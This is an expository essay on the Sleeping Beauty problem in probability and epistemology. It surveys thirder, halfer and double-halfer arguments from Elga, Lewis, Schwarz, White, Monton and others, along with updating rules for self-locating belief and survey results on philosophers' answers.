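While she dreams, Beauty has all the evidence she will have on waking, except that the researchers wake her today. Lewis says that this last piece is irrelevant to the toss, so he should agree that her credence in Heads during the dream is 1/2. Some of that 1/2 must belong to H2, since she can't yet rule it out. Write x for her dreaming credence in H1, which is therefore less than 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she rules out H2 and conditionalizes:

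P(Heads) = x / (x + 1/2)

This is less than 1/2 whenever x is less than 1/2. If she thinks while dreaming that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely, and that the day is independent of the toss, then x is 1/4 and her credence in Heads on waking is 1/3.

A halfer might object that conditionalization applies only when a person could have learned the opposite of what she learned. Ackermans replies with an example. You have lost track of the date in June and think all thirty days equally likely. Someone tosses a coin and will kill you in five seconds if it landed Heads, unless today is 1 June. Five seconds later you are still alive. You could never have learned the opposite, but you should clearly be much more confident of Tails. Conditionalization gives Heads a credence of 1/31. A rule that preserved Lewis's answer would move all the credence in Heads on the other dates to Heads on 1 June, keeping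 the total credence in Heads at 1/2. The Halfer Rule, which some double halfers accept, has this consequence. Conitzer (2015) also argues against the rule in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*.

The other obvious objection is that the original Beauty doesn't dream. But the dreams contain no evidence about the coin, so they can't change the answer if rational credence depends only on evidence. Ackermans adds that a Beauty who doesn't dream can still work out what she would have believed if she had dreamed. This argument seems stronger than Dorr's because it starts from Lewis's own premise and doesn't change the schedule of wakings. It doesn't refute double halfers, who already restrict conditionalization.

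### Schwarz's defence from accuracy

Halfers can still reply that what a person should believe depends on her history as well as her evidence. Schwarz (2025) gives a theory on which it does in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*. He argues that Beauty needs a second-best rule for changing her beliefs because she can't meet the ideal standards: if the coin lands tails, she is bound to forget whatever she learns on Monday. In a blog post, *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, Schwarz describes her as a case of possible "epistemic fission". If the coin lands tails, her Sunday state has two successors, because any way of updating her beliefs from Sunday to Monday also determines what she believes on Tuesday.

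Schwarz has Beauty choose, on Sunday, the rule that she expects to make her later credences most accurate. The result depends on how she treats the two Tails-wakings. If she counts the accuracy of each in full, H1, T1 and T2 all have the same weight, and her best credence in each is 1/3. If she averages the accuracy of the two, T1 and T2 each have half the weight of H1, and her best credences are 1/2 in H1 and 1/4 in each of T1 and T2. Schwarz favours averaging, which also leads to a credence of 2/3 in Heads after Beauty learns that it is Monday.

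Ackermans objects that these figures depend on a detail of Schwarz's version, in which the researchers erase Beauty's memory only on Tails. In Lewis's version they erase it on Monday night however the coin lands. On Heads she therefore wakes on Wednesday remembering nothing after Sunday, so her Sunday state has two successors, as it does on Tails. Averaging then gives 1/3. In Elga's version, where the drug follows every waking, averaging gives 3/7. It is hard to see why Beauty's memories on Wednesday should affect her credence on Monday, when she knows that it isn't Wednesday.

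Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over moments that Beauty can't tell apart. This gives 1/2 in all three versions if she doesn't dream and 1/3 if she does, which is what a halfer needs to set the dreams aside. But he argues that if accuracy is what matters, Beauty should also consider how accurate she will be after she learns that it is Monday. When he gives those later beliefs equal weight and measures inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth, her best credence in Heads on waking is about 0.42. The number depends on both choices, but a halfer would need a reason for ignoring the later beliefs altogether.

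### White's challenge to thirders

White (2006), in *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, found a case that is awkward for the other side. Whenever the original schedule calls for a waking, the researchers switch on a device that wakes Beauty with chance c. If c is less than 1, she may sleep through the whole experiment, so when she wakes, she learns something about the world: the device has woken her at least once. The chance of this is c on Heads and 1 − (1 − c)², or 2c − c², on Tails. If she conditionalizes on it, her credence in Heads is

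c / (c + 2c − c²) = 1 / (3 − c)

The halfer's answer is 1/2 when waking is certain (c = 1), 2/5 when c is 1/2, and close to 1/3 when c is very small. But both steps of Elga's argument work for any value of c, so thirders always answer 1/3.

White thinks this can't be right, because the strength of Beauty's evidence clearly depends on c. In one of his examples, c is 0.1 and the researchers switch on the device once if the coin lands Heads and on 25 successive days if it lands Tails. Beauty's chance of waking at all is 10% if the coin lands Heads and over 90% if it lands Tails. Yet a thirder gives Heads a credence of 1/26, the same as if every scheduled waking were certain to succeed.

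Horgan (2007), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, replies on behalf of thirders that White leaves out part of the evidence. Beauty learns that the researchers have woken her *today*, which is more specific than learning that they have woken her at least once. Horgan has her first set that fact aside and give H1, H2, T1 and T2 a credence of 1/4 each. The chance that the device wakes her today is c in H1, T1 and T2, and 0 in H2. When she then takes her waking into account, c cancels out and the three remaining situations get 1/3 each.

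Horgan's reply explains why c makes no difference, but it works only if Beauty gains relevant evidence by waking, and Elga denies that she gains any new information. Horgan agrees with White that the case is a real difficulty for thirders like himself.

In *A challenge for halfers*, Dorr argues that White's method causes more trouble for halfers. Suppose Beauty can see the weather when she wakes, and each day's weather is independent and equally likely to be in any of n states. Whatever she sees, she learns that she wakes at least once in that weather, which is more likely if she wakes twice. If she conditionalizes on this, her credence in Heads is n/(3n − 1), which is 1/2 if n is 1 but only 10/29, or about 0.34, if n is 10. Real wakings differ in countless small ways, such as the noise of the traffic or how hungry she is. By White's method, her credence in Heads should therefore be very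 close to 1/3 in any realistic version of the experiment.

Dorr applies the same point to Meacham. On Meacham's view, if Beauty wakes with her eyes closed, her credence in Heads should be 1/2, even though she knows that whatever weather she sees when she opens them will bring it close to 1/3. Dorr thinks that if every possible observation would have the same effect on her credence, she doesn't need to look before changing it.

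### A recent defence of one half

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends Lewis's figures, including a credence of 2/3 in Heads after Beauty learns that it is Monday. Zhang is a physicist who approaches the problem through the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement happens in some world. If a quantum measurement replaces the coin, the Heads-world and the Tails-world have equal weight, which Zhang takes to give the answer 1/2 directly. Some philosophers had worried that the interpretation therefore conflicts with the popular answer of 1/3 for an ordinary coin, but Zhang argues that 1/3 is wrong.

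Zhang objects to the long-run argument by describing a game that pays $1 on Heads and $2 on Tails. Over many rounds, a third of the winnings come from Heads, but nobody would conclude that Heads has probability 1/3. Thirders can answer that Beauty is more like someone who holds one of those dollars and wonders which result it came from. Zhang discusses a similar comparison and grants that 1/3 is the right answer to that question, but denies that Beauty faces that question.

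Zhang objects to Elga that Beauty's credence in heads, once she learns that it is Monday, should depend on when the coin is tossed. If the researchers toss it on Monday night, she also learns that the toss is still to come, and Zhang attributes the credence of 1/2 to that information. She can't get that information if they toss the coin on Sunday, so Zhang says that her credence should then be 2/3. But the calculation of 2/3 starts from P(H1) = 1/2 and P(T1) = 1/4, so it already assumes the halfer's answer. Zhang also concedes that the credence should be 1/2 when the toss is on Monday night, and with conditionalization that is enough to put Beauty's credence in heads on waking below 1/2 in that version.

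Zhang also responds to Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty argument. A friend rolls a die and, depending on the result, shows Beauty red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse, if she is awake. Titelbaum argues that her credence in Heads should be 1/3 if she sees red and 1/3 if she sees blue, and so 1/3 in any case. Zhang accepts both conditional credences but points out that "Beauty sees red" and "Beauty sees blue" are not mutually exclusive, because she sees both if the coin lands Tails. Her credence can therefore consistently be 1/2 before she looks.

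The arithmetic is correct if "sees red" means seeing red at some point in the experiment. But Beauty sees only one colour at each waking, and she knows before she looks that either colour will lower her credence to 1/3. Dorr's objection to Meacham therefore also applies to Zhang's defence.

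## Belief change without new information, and why the paper became a standard reference

Elga ends the article by asking what follows if 1/3 is correct. Beauty's credence in Heads would then fall from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 when she wakes on Monday. People normally change their opinions because they learn something or because their thinking goes wrong, and Elga argues that neither has happened to Beauty.

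Beauty has gained no *new information*, by which Elga means evidence that rules out possible worlds she had not already ruled out. She was already certain that she would wake on Monday, and he adds that she could even have known exactly what she would see and hear. Her thinking is also unimpaired, since the researchers don't give her the drug until after this waking. Elga's first lesson is that a perfectly rational person's opinion about the world can still change under these conditions.

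### Why Beauty's credence falls

Elga's explanation is that Beauty starts to count the time as relevant to the coin. In his sense, she counts the time as relevant to a claim if supposing that it is some particular time, one her beliefs leave open, would change her credence in the claim. Suppose that just before the experiment she isn't sure whether it is 1:01 or 1:02. Her credence in Heads is 1/2 on either supposition, so she counts the time as irrelevant.

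When she wakes, it might be Monday or Tuesday. Her credence in Heads is 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday and 0 on the supposition that it is Tuesday. Her overall credence is the average of the two, weighted by her credence in each day:

P(Heads) = 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3

A Lewisian halfer can do the same kind of calculation without lowering her credence in Heads. Her credence that it is Monday is 3/4, and her credence in Heads given Monday is 2/3, so her overall credence in Heads is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. Elga's explanation therefore works only for someone who accepts the Monday premise.

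### The Reflection Principle

The first lesson conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*, which requires a person's credence now to match the credence she is certain she will have later. The principle has obvious exceptions. Someone who expects to be drunk at midnight and certain that she can drive safely should not be certain of it now. Elga therefore considers a very weak version, which applies only if the person will neither receive new information nor suffer a mental mishap in the meantime.

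Beauty violates even this version. On Sunday she is certain that her credence in Heads will be 1/3 on Monday, so the principle requires her to have that credence already. But on Sunday she knows that the coin is fair and what day it is, so her credence should be 1/2. Elga credits the philosopher Ned Hall with pointing out the conflict.

Lewis's figures violate the same principle. Suppose Beauty knows on Sunday that the researchers will tell her on Monday evening what day it is. The announcement isn't new information in Elga's sense, because it rules out no possible worlds. Yet a Lewisian halfer is certain on Sunday that it will raise her credence in Heads from 1/2 to 2/3. Only the double halfer, who stays at 1/2 throughout, obeys the principle in both cases.

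The principle itself may need correcting. In a blog post about trusting people who have self-locating beliefs, Schwarz imagines two people on a long path, talking by phone. If the one in front reports "there are strawberries here", and the one behind knows that his friend is two kilometres ahead, he should conclude that there are strawberries two kilometres down the path, not where he is standing.

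Reflection requires Beauty to trust her later self, and she can make a similar correction. On Sunday she knows that the later self she is considering will wake on Monday, but that self won't know it is Monday. She should therefore adopt the credence in heads that her later self will have *on the supposition that it is Monday*. On Elga's figures this is 1/2, which matches her Sunday credence and removes the conflict, but on Lewis's it is 2/3, so the conflict remains. *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* also extends Reflection to self-locating beliefs and cases of forgetting, with Sleeping Beauty as one of its examples.

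### Whether Beauty has forgotten something

Two replies in the January 2002 issue of *Analysis* question Elga's claim that nothing has gone wrong with Beauty's mind. *Sleeping Beauty and the forgetful Bayesian* (Monton 2002) accepts 1/3 but argues that Beauty has forgotten what day it is, since she knew the day on Sunday and doesn't know it on Monday.

Monton defends calling this forgetting, even though "it is Sunday" is no longer true on Monday. He invents a unit of time, the "Tay", which runs from 11 a.m. one day to 11 a.m. the next. Beauty falls asleep at 11 p.m. on Sunday, certain that it is the first Tay. When she wakes at 9 a.m. on Monday, it is still the first Tay, but she has lost that belief because, for all she knows, it is Tuesday.

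Monton uses another example against Lewis's premise that only new relevant evidence should change a credence. Fred wakes in a windowless room after a very long sleep, sees that his clock reads 11 a.m., and concludes that it is probably light outside. Then he drops the clock and forgets whether it read 11 a.m. or 11 p.m., so he becomes less confident that it is light. His belief that it read one or the other is not new, because he already held it when he remembered the exact reading. His credence changes because he has lost evidence.

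Lewis could restrict his premise to people who haven't lost any evidence, but if Monton is right about the Tay, the restricted premise doesn't apply to Beauty.

Monton also objects to Elga's explanation of the change. He says that the day was relevant to Beauty's credence on Sunday too, because she would have given Heads a credence of 0 if she had thought it was Tuesday. If she had thought all seven days of the week equally likely, her credence would have been (6 × 1/2 + 0)/7 = 3/7. Monton uses "relevant" more broadly than Elga, who applies it only to times that the person thinks it might be, and on Sunday Beauty doesn't think it might be Tuesday. But Monton adds an explanation that Elga leaves out, that Tuesday becomes a possibility for Beauty because she no longer knows what day it is.

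Their remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a mishap. The drug hasn't affected Beauty's memory by Monday morning. She gives up her knowledge of the day because, if it were Tuesday, the drug would have left her in the same state. Giving it up is a sensible response to the possibility that she has forgotten a waking, so she can lose knowledge without reasoning badly.

Arntzenius (2002), in *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty*, also finds Elga's explanation puzzling. He attributes the odd change in belief to the coming memory loss and concludes that Beauty may have no definite credence in Heads. Her bets can't determine one, because they depend on her decision theory as well as her credence. He seems to have accepted 1/3 soon afterwards, since Papineau and Durà-Vilà, in *A thirder and an Everettian*, list him as a thirder on the basis of a 2003 paper.

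Philosophers still disagree about the role of memory loss. According to Schwarz, most treat the puzzle as one about losing track of time, but he thinks the difficulty comes from the possible loss of memory on Monday night.

### Could Beauty's credence be vague?

Monton shows how van Fraassen could use the idea of having no definite credence to rescue Reflection. Van Fraassen had already faced the objection that people who expect to forget things violate the principle. He had a croissant for breakfast, which was unusual for him, and knew he wouldn't remember it a year later. He replied that his later opinion about that morning would be completely vague, represented by a set of credences covering the whole range from 0 to 1. A more general form of Reflection requires only that his present credence lie within the range of his possible later opinions, so any present credence would satisfy it.

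The same treatment gives Beauty a vague credence in heads on Monday. Her credence would be 1/2 if she knew it was Monday and 0 if she knew it was Tuesday, so it covers the range from 0 to 1/2, with her Sunday credence of 1/2 at the upper end. Elga's argument can't rule this out because he assumes that Beauty has a single exact credence in each of H1, T1 and T2.

Monton rejects the proposal because new evidence can't make vague opinions of this kind more precise. Suppose van Fraassen later sees a reliable, dated video of himself eating the croissant. He should become confident that he ate it. The standard method is to conditionalize each credence in the set separately, but conditionalization can't raise a credence of 0 or lower a credence of 1. His opinion therefore still covers everything from 0 to 1. Monton says that Beauty would have the same problem if she learned that it was Monday.

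The objection seems weaker for Beauty than for the croissant. Suppose each member of her set combines the Monday premise with some credence q that it is Tuesday, and so assigns Heads a credence of (1 − q)/2. Only the member with q = 1, which represents certainty that it is Tuesday, assigns Heads 0. If she discards that member when she learns that it is Monday, all the others assign Heads 1/2 after updating, so her credence becomes exact again.

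The vague answer has a practical problem, though. Monton considers another theory of vague credences, on which a range starting at 0 would make Beauty refuse every bet on Heads, even at odds of a million to one, which would be unreasonable.

### Beliefs whose truth changes with time

Elga's second lesson concerns a remark in the 1979 paper where Lewis introduced the two gods. Lewis asked what happens to decision theory if all beliefs are self-locating, and answered "very little". On his view, centred worlds replace possible worlds and the rest of the theory stays the same. Elga replies that at least one new question arises, namely how a rational person should change such beliefs over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis acknowledged in a 1996 footnote that more work was needed.

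The professor who is certain at 11:30 that it is not noon shows the difficulty. His P(noon) is 0, so if he looks at a clock half an hour later and conditionalizes on what he sees, E, to which he had given a credence above 0, his new credence is

P(noon | E) = P(noon and E) / P(E) = 0

This conditional credence is 0 whatever the clock shows. *Jeffrey conditionalization*, a generalisation for uncertain evidence, doesn't help, because it averages the person's old conditional credences, which are all 0.

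Conditionalization works well for questions whose answers don't change as evidence accumulates, such as the atomic number of lead. But "It is now noon" is false at 11:30 and true at 12:00, so a person needs to change their mind about it even if they made no mistake at 11:30.

The encyclopedia compares updating to a conversation between an earlier and a later self. If a friend says "my pants are on fire", you shouldn't come to believe that yours are. In the same way, a person can't simply copy Wednesday's belief "it is raining today" into Thursday. The encyclopedia distinguishes three kinds of replacement rule:

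- *Recentering* rules translate the belief. In Namjoong Kim's version, your credence on Thursday that it rained yesterday should match your credence on Wednesday that it rains today.
- *Decentering* rules pass on only beliefs about the world, such as the belief that it rains on Wednesday. The later self then works out her self-locating beliefs from those. Halpern and Meacham have proposed rules of this kind.
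- *Restriction* rules pass on only beliefs that both selves are certain haven't changed between true and false. This is Titelbaum's approach.

These rules can give the same answer about the rain but different answers about Beauty. She can't translate "today" into "yesterday", because she doesn't know how many days have passed. Under Meacham's rule, her credence in Heads stays at its Sunday value of 1/2 when she wakes, while Titelbaum's approach requires it to fall. This helps explain why Bostrom calls the problem a "test stone" for theories of self-locating belief.

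According to the encyclopedia, philosophers have been proposing new rules for updating beliefs since around 2008, largely in response to Elga's paper, and now generally agree that conditionalization needs to be amended or supplemented. Bradley disagrees, arguing in the PhilArchive abstract of a 2011 paper that in an important range of cases a new belief about the time should not affect beliefs about the world. He therefore opposes new rules for cases where only the time changes, and defends this view against the Sleeping Beauty example.

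In a 2020 paper, Builes discusses *time-slice rationality*, roughly the view that what a person should believe depends only on her state at that moment, so she has no special duty to stay consistent with her earlier self. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he argues that anyone who accepts this view should hold that purely self-locating information is never evidence about the rest of the world. It would follow that learning it is Monday shouldn't change Beauty's credence in Heads, as double halfers maintain.

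### How the problem spread

Elga's paper was easy to respond to because it states the problem in a few sentences and a critic can reject one of its premises while keeping the rest. Lewis rejected only the Monday premise, Weatherson disputed indifference, and Meacham restricted conditionalization.

Lewis's reply also came quickly, in the third issue of *Analysis* for 2001. Elga had used Lewis's centred worlds and criticised a remark of his, and Lewis now defended a solution opposed to Elga's. Short replies followed in the same journal. Papineau and Durà-Vilà, who call Elga's paper "seminal", cite ten later articles on the subject from *Analysis* alone, all published between 2001 and 2007.

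Their own paper is about many-worlds quantum mechanics. In 2007 the philosopher Peter J. Lewis had argued that anyone who accepts many worlds must be a halfer. He began with a simpler case, in which the researchers wake Beauty on both days without tossing a coin. He compared this with a quantum measurement with two equally weighted results. In the many-worlds picture, the observer splits into two successors, one for each result, and neither knows which result is theirs until they look. Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday are in a similar position.

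Before the measurement, believers in many worlds give each result a credence of 1/2, although they think both will happen. Peter Lewis concluded that they should treat Beauty's two wakings the same way, as if a second coin determined whether she woke on Monday or Tuesday. In the full problem she would then wake only once, however the first coin landed, so she would learn nothing about that coin from waking, and her credence in Heads would stay at 1/2.

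Papineau and Durà-Vilà reply that the two cases feel alike but differ in what happens. The measurement produces two branches of reality with one result in each, whereas both of Beauty's wakings happen in a single branch. She should be certain on Sunday that each will happen, so she has no reason to invent a second coin. This reply seems to answer the comparison, though they admit it would be less secure if, as the physicist Lev Vaidman holds, the probabilities of quantum branches come from the successors' ignorance of which branch they are in.

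New work still starts from Elga's wording. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) quotes Elga's statement of the problem and both of his quick answers before turning to betting. Abramowitz thinks earlier betting arguments went wrong by assuming that Beauty should maximise her expected winnings. A person who does that will stake everything on each favourable bet and eventually go bankrupt.

Suppose instead that she wants her wealth to grow over many runs, and that at each waking she stakes a fraction b of it on Tails at even odds. One Heads run and one Tails run together multiply her wealth by

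(1 − b)(1 + b)²

which is greatest when b is 1/3. She gets the same answer whether she counts runs and gives Heads 1/2 or counts wakings and gives Heads 1/3.

Abramowitz also proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that make her wealth grow can't fall victim to a Dutch book, but that a halfer can. In one example, the halfer's waking bet multiplies her wealth by 3/2 on Heads and by just over 2/3 on Tails. A single bet looks slightly favourable to her, but on Tails she bets twice, which multiplies her wealth by about 4/9. If she allows for this, she refuses the bet, so the halfer's old reply to betting arguments still works.

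Walleghem (2026), in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, uses the problem to examine Frauchiger and Renner's paradox about observers in quantum theory. The paradox assumes that if one observer knows that another has reached a conclusion using a theory they both accept, the first can adopt that conclusion too. Walleghem argues that Beauty's case violates this assumption without any quantum theory. An outsider who doesn't know the day and hasn't looked into her room should give Heads 1/2, while Beauty, who is awake, should give it 1/3. If the outsider opens the door and finds her awake, he should lower his credence to 1/3. Walleghem therefore reformulates the paradox so that observers need to agree only when they meet and talk.

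The thesis supports Elga's answer but not his first lesson, because it treats being awake as ordinary evidence. If each waking lasts z hours, Beauty is awake for z of the 48 hours on Heads and 2z on Tails, so the probability of Heads given that she is awake is 1/3. The outsider clearly learns something when he finds her awake, since he might have found her asleep. But a halfer can refuse to apply the same calculation to Beauty, because it requires treating her present moment as if someone had picked it at random from the 48 hours.

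### What philosophers answer

Papineau and Durà-Vilà wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of philosophers were thirders and that they knew of only one definite halfer in print, David Lewis. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which put a hundred questions to academic philosophers, gives a different picture. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* list these answers to the Sleeping Beauty question:

| Answer | Share of 429 respondents |
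|---|---|
| Accept or lean towards one-third | 27.74% |
| Accept or lean towards one-half | 18.65% |
| Other | 53.61% |

The percentages leave out another 702 people who skipped the question or said they weren't familiar enough with it, the largest number for any of the survey's 60 additional questions. More than half of the 429 people included didn't choose either answer. Among those who did, about 60% favoured one-third, a clear lead but much smaller than the one Papineau and Durà-Vilà described among published authors.
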